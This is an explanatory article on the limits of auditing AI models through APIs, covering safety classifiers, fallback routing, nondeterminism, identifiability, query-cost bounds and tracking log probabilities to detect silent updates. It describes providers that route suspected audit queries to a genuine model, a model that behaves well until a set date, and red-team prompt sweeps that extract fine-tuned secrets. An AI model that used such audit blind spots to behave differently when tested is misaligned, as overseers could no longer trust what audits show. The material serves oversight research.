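# What external auditors can and cannot verify about an AI model through its API

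## What does an auditor see through an API?

An AI audit is a systematic check of an AI system against the claims, expectations or standards that apply to it. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) takes a similar definition from a recent book. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, are hard to audit because the companies that sell them mostly keep them on their own computers. Customers reach a model through an API (application programming interface): their program sends text to a web address and gets text back. Outside auditors usually have the same access. They choose the inputs and read the outputs, and they have to infer everything else, which engineers call system identification.

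Here, an endpoint is one address at which one company, the provider, serves one named model. The provider may or may not have developed the model. The model consists of its weights, the billions of numbers that training produced. A query passes through many other systems before it reaches the weights, though auditors often talk as if it went straight to them.

### One request from start to finish

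Suppose an auditor tests whether a model will write working attack code for a known software flaw by asking for the code, and gets a refusal. That refusal may well have come from something other than the model.

An API's responses can depend on who is asking. OpenAI runs a reviewed programme for security professionals. Under the rules in its *Cybersecurity checks*, access and model behaviour depend on the approved organisation and project, so two customers using the same model may get different results. Certain approved customers of GPT-6 Astra receive fewer refusals when they switch the programme on for a request. If an account sends many requests that OpenAI's systems flag as risky, OpenAI may also temporarily run extra checks on every request from that account to some GPT-5.6 models, whatever the subject. An auditor who spends a week asking for attack code may therefore get slower responses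 to unrelated questions.

Next, the provider may place a system prompt, which is text that comes before the user's message. Callers can usually supply one as well. Even a short system prompt can affect the output. In April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to its coding product, Claude Code, to keep answers brief. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, one evaluation later showed a 3% drop for two models, and the company withdrew the instruction four days after adding it. The change affected the product and not the API, but an outsider testing the product would have seen somewhat worse code without seeing the instruction.

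Safety classifiers also screen requests to several Claude models. These programs sort requests by risk and can block one before the model writes anything. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that the caller then gets an ordinary successful response with "refusal" as the reason for stopping and a category such as "cyber", which harmless security work can also trigger. If the caller has turned on fallback, a router passes the blocked request to a different Claude model and may send later turns of that conversation directly to the second model for about an hour.

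If the request gets past these steps, the model's weights are used to process it, and sampling settings determine how the service picks words from the result. A filter may also read the answer as it comes out. The classifiers described in Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* can stop a reply midway. The caller then receives the text and a bill in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. An auditor can learn something from the bill too, because Anthropic charges for a biology refusal that arrives before any output but not for a cyber one.

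When a request for code is refused, the refusal could have come from a classifier or the model, and a different account might have got the code. Anthropic's *fable 5 fallback billing guide* distinguishes classifier blocks from the model's own refusals, but both reach the caller with the same stop reason. To tell which classifier acted, the auditor has to rely on another field, which the provider fills in. According to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), one of the basic limits of querying is that the auditor cannot study the input and output filters separately from the rest of the system.

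Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Ventor-QTest*, a method for checking companies that host other developers' models, therefore define the thing under test as a served model instance. They write the provider's claim as

$$C = (m, \nu, q, \phi, \mathcal{E}),$$

where $m$ is the model family, $\nu$ the version, $q$ the numerical precision of the weights, $\phi$ the sampling and serving settings, and $\mathcal{E}$ the behaviour of the API itself, such as the format of tool calls. A mismatch in the returned text counts against the whole bundle. The text alone cannot tell the auditor which part changed, or whether anyone meant to change it.

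### From scores to words

The model's own contribution is a list of numbers. A language model produces text one token at a time, and at each step it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature. For example, a model with a vocabulary of three tokens might continue "The capital of Australia is" with logits of 2 for "Canberra", 1 for "Sydney" and 0 for "a". At $T = 1$ the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. At $T = 0.5$ they are 87%, 12% and 2%, and at $T = 0.1$ the probability of "Canberra" is about 99.995%. Providers treat $T = 0$ as an instruction to pick the most likely token every time.

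Some APIs also return log probabilities, the logarithms of these probabilities at $T = 1$. In the example they are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. The gaps between them equal the gaps between the logits, so the conversion loses very little information. An auditor who sees only text has to estimate the probabilities by counting replies. Estimating the 24% for "Sydney" with a standard error of one percentage point takes roughly 1,850 replies, whereas a single reply with log probabilities gives the figure directly.

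Most API endpoints do not return log probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) tested every endpoint on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers. Of the 710 that answered, 164 (23%) returned log probabilities, and only for the top 5 to 20 tokens.

### How much the auditor gets to see

The usual names for levels of access come from software testing. With black-box access, the auditor chooses inputs and sees only the returned text or actions. Grey-box access adds some numerical output, usually log probabilities. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the model computes while producing an answer, and can retrain the model to see what behaviors emerge. Casper and colleagues added a fourth kind, outside-the-box access, which covers documents, training data,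 source code and the developer's internal test results. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), each of the first three levels includes the one before it, while outside-the-box access is separate, because an auditor could read internal documents without ever querying the model.

The meaning of "grey-box" access varies. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it to mean having the logs, system prompts and tool records of a deployed system but not the weights, which is roughly the position of a business that rents a model. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) avoids the ambiguity by numbering the levels of access: 0 for the output, 1 for logits or log probabilities, 2 for the model's last internal layer, and so on inward. Auditors want higher levels of access, but companies resist, citing trade secrets and privacy. Researchers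 still disagree about how much an audit can do at the lowest level.

The label "black-box" also doesn't specify which service the auditor is querying. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) includes in its taxonomy black-box arrangements in which evaluators query a version of the model before release that does not refuse, with the classifiers off. An evaluator who has to wait for the commercial product queries the model with all the safeguards on, and these can hide what the model is able to do. Both evaluators have black-box access, but the pre-release evaluator is in a far better position to answer the attack-code question.

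### Why the same question gets different answers

Replies to the same prompt often differ even at temperature zero, where they should match. At higher temperatures, differences are expected because the service samples tokens at random.

The root cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition affects the result: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that computing one row of a matrix product by itself on a graphics chip gives a different result from computing it in a batch of 2,048 rows, because the software picks a different order of addition for a different batch size. The paper rejects the popular explanation that the chip's many cores finish in an unpredictable order and so add things up differently each time, because multiplying the same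 two matrices a thousand times gives results that agree to the last bit.

Providers process many customers' requests together in batches, and batch size depends on how busy the server is, so a reply can depend on how many other requests arrive at the same time. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces differences in responses to the number and version of the chips as well as to batch size. It also found that the probability of the top token varied several times as much in BF16, a common 16-bit number format, as in FP16, which rounds more finely.

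Most of these small numerical variations don't change the visible output. But when two tokens are nearly tied for most likely, a tiny error can change which one is chosen, and every later token depends on that choice. Some APIs accept a seed, a number that fixes the random draws, but as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, a seed doesn't prevent variation in the arithmetic. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes thousands of fixed-seed completions from OpenAI's API in which the outputs still diverged, though rarely and at a small number of positions. Log probabilities vary too. When Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks in August 2025, the returned values fluctuated around an average.

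A changed answer on its own is weak evidence that the model has changed. The auditor also needs to know how much answers vary when the model stays the same.

### Telling a change from noise

An auditor can use a statistical test to check whether an endpoint behaves like a trusted copy of a model. Suppose the trusted copy, when prompted to flip a coin, returns "heads" exactly half the time. The auditor sends the endpoint the same prompt 20 times. The null hypothesis, the assumption that the test may reject, is that the endpoint also returns heads half the time. The auditor decides beforehand to flag the endpoint if it returns heads 5 times or fewer, or 15 times or more.

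An unaltered endpoint lands in that range by chance 4.1% of the time, which is the test's false-alarm rate. If the endpoint runs an altered model that outputs heads 80% of the time, the test flags it in 80% of audits, which is the test's power against that change. Power is much lower for smaller changes. Against a model that outputs heads 60% of the time, it falls to 13%, and the auditor needs about 200 queries to raise it to nearly 80% at a similar false-alarm rate. Researchers often also report a p-value, the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis holds. For 16 heads in 20, it is 1.2%.

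The cut-off of 15 was a choice, and a stricter one would give fewer false alarms but less power. Researchers can compare methods without choosing a cut-off by using ROC AUC, which is the chance that a random altered endpoint scores higher on the test than a random unaltered one. If three unaltered endpoints score 1, 2 and 4, and three altered ones score 3, 5 and 6, the altered endpoint scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

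A test with a good AUC can still raise too many false alarms to be usable. Someone who ran the coin test every hour at a 4.1% false-alarm rate would get about 360 false alarms a year from an endpoint that never changed.

### Three kinds of provider

All of this treats the endpoint as a passive object, like a coin. How far that assumption holds depends on the provider.

An honest provider serves the model it names and accurately reports what it did. Its outputs may still differ slightly from a trusted copy's because of different serving software or batching, which Wu and colleagues allow an honest company to use. But when a response includes the name of the model that answered, the auditor can accept it and use the queries to test behaviour.

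A careless provider means to do the same but fails. Anthropic's incident report *Model output quality* (2025) describes a bug that degraded a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, and a second bug that overlapped with it. The affected services included the API. In the similar Claude Code trouble of 2026, three changes affected different portions of traffic on different dates, and Anthropic's own evaluations did not at first reproduce the problems users reported. Such a provider believes its labels, but they may be wrong. Because these bugs affect auditors' requests in the same way as anyone else's, random sampling works if the auditor sends enough requests over a long enough period. An audit of 100 requests has a 37% chance of missing a fault that affects 1% of requests.

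A strategic provider adapts to being audited. In Wu and colleagues' version, it guesses whether each request is a test, sends likely tests to the genuine model, and sends everything else to a cheaper one. An auditor who receives a thousand perfect answers then learns how the endpoint handles audit questions, but very little about how it handles other users' requests. Companies already use similar mechanisms, such as account checks and fallback routing, to sort requests by sender and content for safety reasons they state openly.

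The kind of provider matters much less for refuting a claim than for verifying it. If the claim is "this service never writes attack code" and the service returns working attack code, the claim is false, whoever runs the service. The output alone doesn't show that the named model wrote the code, because the router may have sent the request to another model. Statistical refutations are narrower. When Wu and colleagues' test rejects an endpoint, it establishes a mismatch only for the prompts, settings and period that the auditor used.

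Verification requires more than API responses. If 300 requests produce no failures, an auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. That conclusion covers only similar requests from the same account in the same period, and it holds only if the provider did not recognise the requests as an audit. More requests without a failure would lower the 1% bound, but the same conditions would apply. For some claims, more requests do not help at all, because two different systems can respond identically to every request the auditor is allowed to send.

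## Which properties can queries settle, and how many queries does it take?

Engineers call two systems observationally equivalent if they give the same distribution of outputs for every permitted input. Such systems were a problem for engineers long before language models. In system identification, an engineer sends inputs to a system such as a helicopter, records how it responds, and fits equations to the record. Sometimes two different sets of equations fit equally well, no matter how long the record is or how exact the instruments are. The usual advice is therefore to check mathematically, before any experiment, whether perfect data would single out one set of equations. Auditors can make the same kind of check before they pay for queries.

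### Systems that no query can tell apart

Write $P_S(y \mid x)$ for the probability that system $S$ returns output $y$ to input $x$, where $x$ may be a whole series of requests. Systems $S$ and $S'$ are observationally equivalent when

$$P_S(y \mid x) = P_{S'}(y \mid x) \quad \text{for every output } y \text{ and every permitted input } x.$$

A property is identifiable if no two observationally equivalent candidates differ on it, so unlimited queries would settle it. The definition applies to one property at a time, which suits auditors because they don't need to know an endpoint's weights to find out whether it writes attack code.

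Temperature is a simple example of a property that is not identifiable. Suppose provider A runs a model with logits $z_i$ at a temperature $T$ that it keeps to itself, while provider B runs a model with logits $z_i/T$ at temperature 1. Softmax gives both the same probabilities:

$$P_A(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}} = \frac{e^{(z_i/T)/1}}{\sum_j e^{(z_j/T)/1}} = P_B(i)$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 at temperature 0.5 produce "Canberra" 87% of the time, and so do logits of 4, 2 and 0 at temperature 1. Letting callers set their own temperature $\tau$ on top of the provider's temperature $T$ doesn't help tell the two systems apart, because both then divide each logit $z_i$ by $T\tau$.

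Queries can still determine the gaps between the logits divided by the temperature, but not the gaps and the temperature separately. Engineers call this partial identification. It also occurs in a physiological model of blood sugar, where one number for how much insulin the cells secrete and another for how strongly the body responds to it enter the equations only as a product. Measurements of blood sugar and insulin can be used to calculate the product but not the two factors. A language model's final layer has similar symmetries, which limit what anyone can recover of its weights.

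An extra output can distinguish the two providers even when their replies match. If each API also returns log probabilities, and computes them before applying the provider's hidden temperature, provider A reports −0.41 for "Canberra" and provider B reports −0.14. Identifiability therefore depends on what the auditor can see as well as on the system. Similarly, an auditor needs some further output to tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter.

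In other cases the data confine a quantity to a range, which statisticians call set identification. Suppose an endpoint claims to serve a model that answers 90% of a certain kind of question correctly, but the endpoint scores 81%. The auditor suspects that the provider sends a share $s$ of the requests to a cheaper model with accuracy $a$. Then

$$0.9(1-s) + as = 0.81, \quad \text{so} \quad s = \frac{0.09}{0.9 - a}.$$

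If the cheaper model gets everything wrong, the share $s$ is 10%. If it scores 81%, $s$ is 100%. If the auditor looks only at scores, another million questions would measure the overall 81% score more precisely but barely narrow the range for $s$. If the auditor learns that the provider's only cheaper model scores 60%, $s$ must be 30%.

That last step used a fact about the provider that did not come from any query. The fact shrank the candidate set, which is the set of systems the auditor is willing to consider before the first query. A smaller candidate set makes more properties identifiable, but the conclusion then depends on how good the reasons were for excluding the other systems. If the provider has a second cheap model that the auditor has never heard of, the 30% may be wrong, and the auditor could not tell from the scores. Several candidates usually still fit the answers after an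 audit, and the provider can switch among them without contradicting any recorded answer. This concern motivates manipulation-proof auditing.

### Inputs that carry information

An auditor who sends the wrong inputs can't determine even an identifiable property. For example, if a device's output is $b_1$ times the current input plus $b_2$ times the previous input, an engineer who holds the input at 1 learns only the sum $b_1 + b_2$. Switching the input on and off reveals each number in a few steps. Engineers call an input persistently exciting if it varies enough to reveal all the unknowns. Similarly, an auditor who sends a language model only short English questions gets no evidence about how it handles long documents or Finnish.

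*Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (You, 2026) examines whether a fixed mixture of other models could reproduce a given model's behaviour. Part of the analysis assumes that each model's response is a weighted sum of $d$ known features of the input. If responses have no noise, $d$ queries then determine all $d$ weights exactly, provided that no input's feature vector is a linear combination of the others. Repeating a query adds no information, because it gives the same equation each time.

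You also proves that logs cannot replace chosen inputs for this purpose. If each model has answered only the traffic that happened to reach it, two collections of models can produce identical logs of any length, even though the model in question is redundant in one and irreplaceable in the other. A regulator with a year of a provider's logs could therefore be less able to answer such a question than one who can send a few hundred prompts of its own to every model.

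The best inputs also depend on the question. Border inputs, where two tokens are almost equally likely, are very sensitive to small changes in a model, but they would be a poor basis for estimating how often it gives bad medical advice.

### Where the analogy is loose

Changing one word of a prompt can turn a language model's refusal into an answer, so an auditor can't assume that similar prompts get similar responses. Engineers usually do assume that similar inputs give similar outputs, which lets them learn a good deal about everything in between from a few dozen measurements. They also tend to work with equations that have a modest number of unknowns, whereas a language model has billions of weights, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{50}$ possible prompts of just ten tokens.

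The endpoint may also change during the audit. Queries sent in the same busy hour may share a disturbance from batching, so averaging them removes less noise than averaging independent measurements would. Some experiments alter the system for later ones, as when risky requests trigger OpenAI's extra checks on an account. A strategic provider may also treat an auditor differently from other users, whereas a helicopter flies the same way whoever is testing it. Control engineers do sometimes design systems to resist identification, as a defence against attackers, but an auditor may not know whether a provider has done this.

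Auditors can try thousands of inputs from the same starting point, which an engineer who has crashed the helicopter cannot do. This is possible because each API conversation starts afresh, apart from effects such as those account checks.

### Locks, teachers and finite experiments

In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), Edward Moore studied machines that have a finite number of internal states and respond to one input symbol at a time. He showed that the results of any finite experiment are consistent with more than one machine, because someone could build a larger machine that copies the original for as long as the experiment lasts and then behaves differently. A model that behaves well until a certain date would be such a machine.

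If an experimenter knows that a machine has at most $n$ states and can restart it, they can determine its behavior with certainty by trying every input shorter than $2n$ symbols. This works because any two such machines that behave differently will differ on at least one of those inputs. For ten states and two symbols, that takes about a million inputs. A language model with a context window of 100,000 tokens is also a finite machine, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 it can hold $10^{500{,}000}$ different contexts, so the bound is of no practical use.

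Even a small machine can take many queries to identify. A combination lock that opens for only one sequence of 20 binary digits needs just 22 states. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) studies learners who try to identify an unknown set, such as the sequences that open the lock, by asking questions about it. A membership query tests whether a given item is in the set, much as an ordinary API request tests whether a given prompt produces the behaviour. To find how many queries the worst case takes, Angluin imagines an adversary who has not yet chosen a combination and answers "no" to every attempt. Each "no" eliminates one combination, so the adversary can continue without contradiction until only one remains. That takes $2^{20} - 1 = 1{,}048{,}575$ attempts, and each further digit roughly doubles the number.

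In an equivalence query, which is much more powerful, the learner proposes a complete description of the system, and a teacher either confirms it or returns an input on which it is wrong. In 1987 Angluin showed that a learner with both kinds of query can identify any finite-state machine in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows as a fixed power of the machine's size and the length of the teacher's counterexamples. The lock shows that membership queries alone are not enough to do this in polynomial time, even if the learner knows a bound on the machine's size, and *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries* (Angluin, 1990) shows the same for equivalence queries alone.

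The teacher's contribution is clearest in the lock example. If the learner can propose "this lock never opens", the only possible counterexample is the combination, so, as Angluin notes, a single answer reveals it, replacing a million failed attempts. An API has no such teacher, and the closest substitute an auditor can hope for is a whistleblower or a developer who discloses a known failure.

As a practical substitute, Angluin suggests checking the description against randomly drawn inputs. If the description is wrong for a fraction $\epsilon$ of inputs, weighted by how often they come up, then $q$ random inputs all miss the errors with probability at most $(1-\epsilon)^q$. A description that passes enough of these checks is probably approximately correct, but it can still be wrong about rare inputs. In the case of the lock, a learner who has drawn enough sequences without opening it can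 name any untried combination and still count as approximately correct, because the real one so rarely comes up.

Candidates with more structure take fewer queries to learn. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) proves that an algorithm can efficiently learn any language model of approximately low logit rank, using a number of queries polynomial in the relevant parameters. Roughly, a model has low logit rank if, in a table of its logits with a row for each prompt and a column for each continuation, the rows can be approximated by combinations of a few basic rows. The paper argues that this is a reasonable approximation of modern language models. But the algorithm needs the raw logits, which most commercial endpoints don't return.

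An investigator who finds text online and wants to know which model wrote it can't choose any inputs. *Can adversarial attacks by large language models be attributed?* (Cebrian, Abeliuk and Telle, 2024) applies a theory E. Mark Gold published in 1967 to this problem. Gold's learner sees every string an unknown source can produce, one at a time in any order, and must eventually settle on the right source. Suppose one source can write any number of x's in a row and each of the others has a maximum length. A learner who has seen up to 50 x's can't tell whether the limit is 50 or there is no limit, and the same is true at every greater length. If the list of candidates is finite and only the set of strings each can produce matters, the learner always succeeds eventually.

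In a new negative result, Cebrian and colleagues show that even two candidates can be impossible to tell apart if both can produce the same strings and differ only in how often they produce each one. In their setting, an adversary chooses the order of the strings and can hide these frequencies. They acknowledge that samples drawn from the model could reveal the frequencies, and an API auditor gets such samples. Their description of unlimited data as the most favourable setting for a defender is therefore doubtful for this result. In the paper's example, one source writes an odd number of x's half the time and the other does so five-sixths of the time. An auditor who draws 30 strings and guesses the second source if at least 21 have an odd number of x's has about a 2% chance of error, whichever source it is.

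The size of the candidate set is a bigger problem for auditors. Assuming that people fine-tune each open model on at most one public dataset, Cebrian and colleagues count more than 30,000 possible model variants by 2025, with the number doubling about every six months. This would still be manageable if the auditor could always find a question that split the remaining candidates in half, since 15 clean answers can distinguish 32,768 candidates. The combination lock takes so many attempts because no question splits the candidates this way, and each attempt only separates one candidate from the rest.

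### What a clean record is worth

A claim that something never happens has the same structure as the lock. Suppose a model always gives the same reply to a given prompt, and its provider says that none of $N$ prompts will make it reveal a secret. An auditor who has tried $N - 1$ of them without a leak cannot rule out a leak on the last one, so certifying the claim takes all $N$ queries.

Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses Versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, prove this and then measure how much auditors miss when they stop early. They fine-tuned two open models to memorise fictional 16-character secrets but refuse to reveal them. For each secret they built 4,096 prompts by combining eight versions each of the role, the request, the output format and the pressure applied, and ran them all. In 30 of 48 combinations of a secret and a model version, the model leaked the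 secret on at least one prompt.

An auditor who picked 256 of the 4,096 prompts at random would be expected to find no leak in 41% of those 30 cases. Most of the misses came from 13 cases with seven leaking prompts or fewer. When seven prompts leak, a random sample of 256 misses all of them about 64% of the time. When only one leaks, the auditor would have to run 3,892 prompts for a 95% chance of finding it. Feng and Stiller also tried directing the search towards the kinds of prompt that had already leaked. This found many more leaks in cases where the search had found one, but it missed about as many leaking cases as random selection did, presumably because the search has no leaks to guide it until it finds the first.

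The results of running the complete list of prompts hold only for the conditions of the run. One secret leaked on a single prompt when the researchers ran prompts in batches of eight, but on none when they ran them one at a time, and an API auditor doesn't control the batching.

Access to the weights would not always make certification fast. Feng and Stiller prove that, given a full description of a model with fixed outputs, anyone can check a supplied leak quickly, but certifying that no prompt leaks is co-NP-complete. No known method for such problems avoids exponential time in the worst case. Some restricted designs allow fast certification, and so does a trusted filter that replaces any leaking output. Those guarantees come from the system's structure, which an outsider can't see through an API.

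Auditors who can't try everything can still put a limit on how often a behaviour occurs. If it occurs on a fraction $p$ of requests, the chance that $n$ independent random requests all miss it is $(1-p)^n$. For 95% confidence, the auditor rules out any $p$ that would make a clean record less than 5% likely:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

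The $3/n$ rule gave the earlier limit of 1% for 300 clean requests. Feng and Stiller calculate that 256 clean prompts drawn from a set of 4,096 still allow up to 46 leaking prompts in the set, while the rule gives 48. Their figure is slightly lower because they never draw the same prompt twice.

Getting the upper confidence limit on the failure rate below one in a million takes about 3 million requests with no failures. At a cent each, those requests would cost $30,000. If the true rate were one in a million, a service handling ten million requests a day would still fail ten times a day on average.

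To be likely to pass, the service must also have a true failure rate well below the limit. If the rate is one in two million, the service has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 3 million requests, and so failing the audit. For an 80% chance of passing, it needs a rate of about one in 13 million. An audit that tolerates one failure needs about 4.7 million requests to test for the same limit.

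When replies vary at random, one clean reply to each prompt is not enough to show that none of the prompts on the list leak. The auditor could instead try to show that no prompt leaks more than 1% of the time, which takes about 300 clean replies per prompt, or roughly 1.2 million for a list of 4,096.

### The price of small differences

Many audits estimate an average instead, for example to check whether a model has got worse at mathematics. If the true accuracy is $p$, a score on $n$ questions has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. To detect a drop of size $g$, the auditor has to bring this error well below $g$, so the number of questions grows as $1/g^2$, and detecting a drop half as large takes four times as many questions.

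For a comparison of two endpoints, or of one endpoint at two times, with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, the number of questions per side is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, [\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}.$$

Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% takes about 290 questions on each side of the comparison. Detecting a fall to 75% takes about 1,090, and a fall to 79% takes about 25,600.

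The auditor needs fewer queries if both endpoints get the same questions, because differences in question difficulty then cancel out. If the endpoints differ in correctness on only 5% of the questions, about 3,900 shared questions are enough to detect a one-point drop in accuracy. Log probabilities also reduce the number of queries needed.

These savings change the constant and leave the $1/g^2$ in place. To show that no cleverer test can escape it, You reduces the problem to its simplest form, in which a tester has to decide whether the mean of some noisy measurements is zero or $\gamma$. With noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and an error probability of at most $\delta$, any test needs on the order of

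$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\gamma^2} \log \frac{1}{\delta}$$

measurements. Higher confidence is relatively cheap. Cutting $\delta$ from 5% to 0.25% only doubles the number, while cutting $\gamma$ by the same factor of 20 multiplies it by 400. You also shows that in this worst case, detecting that a difference exists costs about as much as measuring it.

Choosing inputs well may not save many queries here. The text of You's paper describes a roughly tenfold advantage over passive sampling in a simulation, but the accompanying figure shows passive sampling needing only 1.24 times as many queries at a 5% error rate.

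An auditor needs far fewer queries when a single reply can be conclusive. Suppose a provider sends 10% of requests to a cheaper model. If the auditor could recognise every substitute answer, 29 queries would catch at least one with 95% probability, because $0.9^{29}$ is 4.7%. If instead the auditor sees only scores, and the genuine model gets 80% of questions right and the cheaper one 60%, the substitution lowers the average to 78%. Detecting that drop with 80% power takes about 6,500 questions per side. This is why so much work on identifying models goes into finding prompts whose answers reveal which model wrote them.

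### Claims sorted by form

The form of a claim therefore determines much of what an audit can achieve, even before the auditor chooses a method. In the table, $N$ is the number of permitted prompts, $n$ the number of queries, $p$ the frequency of a behaviour and $g$ the size of a difference. Query counts are for 95% confidence where that applies, and they assume that the provider treats the auditor like any other customer.

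| Form of claim | Example | Identifiable? | How the cost grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | "This endpoint sometimes writes attack code." | Yes. One example proves it. | About $3/p$ random queries to find an example; up to $N$ if only one prompt works |
| Equality | "This endpoint behaves like the reference model." | Yes for the output distributions, though a finite test can only refute equality or bound the difference. No for whether the weights are the same. | About $1/g^2$ for a difference on the tested prompts; about $3/p$ if a share $p$ of answers is recognisably foreign; up to $N$ if only one prompt differs |
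| Average level | "It answers 80% of these questions correctly." | Yes, for a stated distribution of prompts. | About $1/g^2$ for a precision of $g$ |
| Universal absence | "No prompt makes it reveal the secret." | Yes in principle, if the list of prompts is finite. | $N$ queries if replies are fixed; about $300N$ to limit every prompt to a 1% rate; $n$ clean random queries only bound the overall frequency at $3/n$ |
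| Internal cause | "The model refused, and no filter was involved." | No, unless the candidate set already excludes every other explanation. | No number of queries is enough |

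## Has the model changed since the last check?

An auditor who suspects that an endpoint has changed can compare its current replies with its earlier replies to the same prompts. This is the easiest kind of equality claim to test because the auditor doesn't need the weights, a trusted copy or any knowledge of what the provider runs. The prompts don't need right answers either, since any systematic difference in the replies counts as a change. The main drawback is that the comparison can't reveal that the provider was already serving the wrong model when the auditor sent the first query.

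A model's behaviour can change a lot while its name stays the same. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that eight of the nine AI developers it examined publish release notes, but only two flag changes that matter for safety. DeepSeek's release notes show that the name deepseek-chat covered ten releases in nineteen months. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) measured how often ChatGPT models encourage delusional users, and got opposite results from the same API endpoint two months apart.

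### Rerunning a benchmark

Early studies used benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, to look for changes. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT at the time. GPT-4's accuracy at telling primes from composites fell from 84% to 51% on a set of 1,000 numbers, half of them prime.

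Most of the drop occurred because the June version usually didn't reason step by step as the prompt asked, not because its arithmetic had collapsed. Its average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4, and it called nearly every number composite. The March version had scored only 60% when the prompt left out the step-by-step instruction.

The coding results are even more misleading. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as returned and passed their tests fell from 52% to 10%, because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks. Once Chen and colleagues removed the marks, 70% passed, so the code itself had improved.

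Chen and colleagues also checked how much answers vary when the model has not changed. On an opinion survey, two runs of the March version of GPT-3.5 disagreed on 2.8% of questions, and two runs of the June version disagreed on 7.0%. Between the two versions, 27% of answers differed, which is far too many to be noise. But OpenAI openly offered the versions as different snapshots, so the study measured the effects of an announced update rather than detecting an unannounced one.

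Auditors have to test often to catch silent updates, and benchmarks are expensive to repeat. Chauvin and colleagues mention DailyBench, a project that ran a small benchmark on five models four times a day. It stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Benchmarks can also miss changes, since a shift in the model's probabilities affects the score only if it makes a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right, and changes in opposite directions cancel out. On a medical exam, 12% of GPT-4's answers changed between March and June, but its score fell by only about four points. Detecting a one-point drop can take tens of thousands of questions, as calculated in the previous section.

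### Tracking log probabilities

A model's log probabilities can change even when its answer stays the same. In log probability tracking, a method from Chauvin and colleagues, the auditor sends an endpoint the single letter "x", requests one token in reply, and records the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. The auditor repeats this several times, then runs the same set of requests again later.

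The two sets of replies may not list the same tokens, because the API returns only the top few. If a token is missing from a reply, the auditor fills in the lowest log probability in that reply, since the missing value can't be higher. The next step is to average each token's log probability within each set, which smooths out the noise from batching. The test statistic is the average gap between the two sets:

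$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|,$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens seen and $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the averages for token $i$ before and after.

A permutation test then shows whether $S$ is larger than chance would produce. If nothing has changed, it shouldn't matter which replies came first, so the auditor pools the replies from both checks, splits them at random many times, and recalculates $S$ for each split. The p-value is the fraction of random splits with an $S$ at least as large as the original.

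Suppose one token's log probability was −1.40, −1.41 and −1.42 in three replies last week and is −1.48, −1.49 and −1.50 in three replies today. The averages differ by 0.08. There are 20 ways to split the six values into two groups of three, and only the real split and the same split with the groups swapped give a gap that large, so the p-value is 10%. With three replies from each date, the p-value can never be lower than that. With ten from each, there are 184,756 splits, and the p-value can be as low as about 1 in 92,000.

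Even the prompt "x" can reveal a change made for an unrelated purpose, because fine-tuning (further training on new examples) usually alters all the weights, which slightly shifts the probabilities for almost any prompt. When Chauvin and colleagues compared 16 prompts, AUC was only about 1% higher for the longest than for the shortest.

The paper introduces a benchmark, TinyChange, to measure how sensitively each method detects small changes. The benchmark produces 58 altered versions of a model, some barely different from the original. The alterations include 1 to 512 steps of fine-tuning, random noise added to the weights, and pruning, which sets a fraction of the weights to zero. The paper applies the benchmark to five open models and compares its own method with two others. One uses 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. The other, Model Equality Testing, compares the distributions of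 longer answers to 25 prompts.

| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

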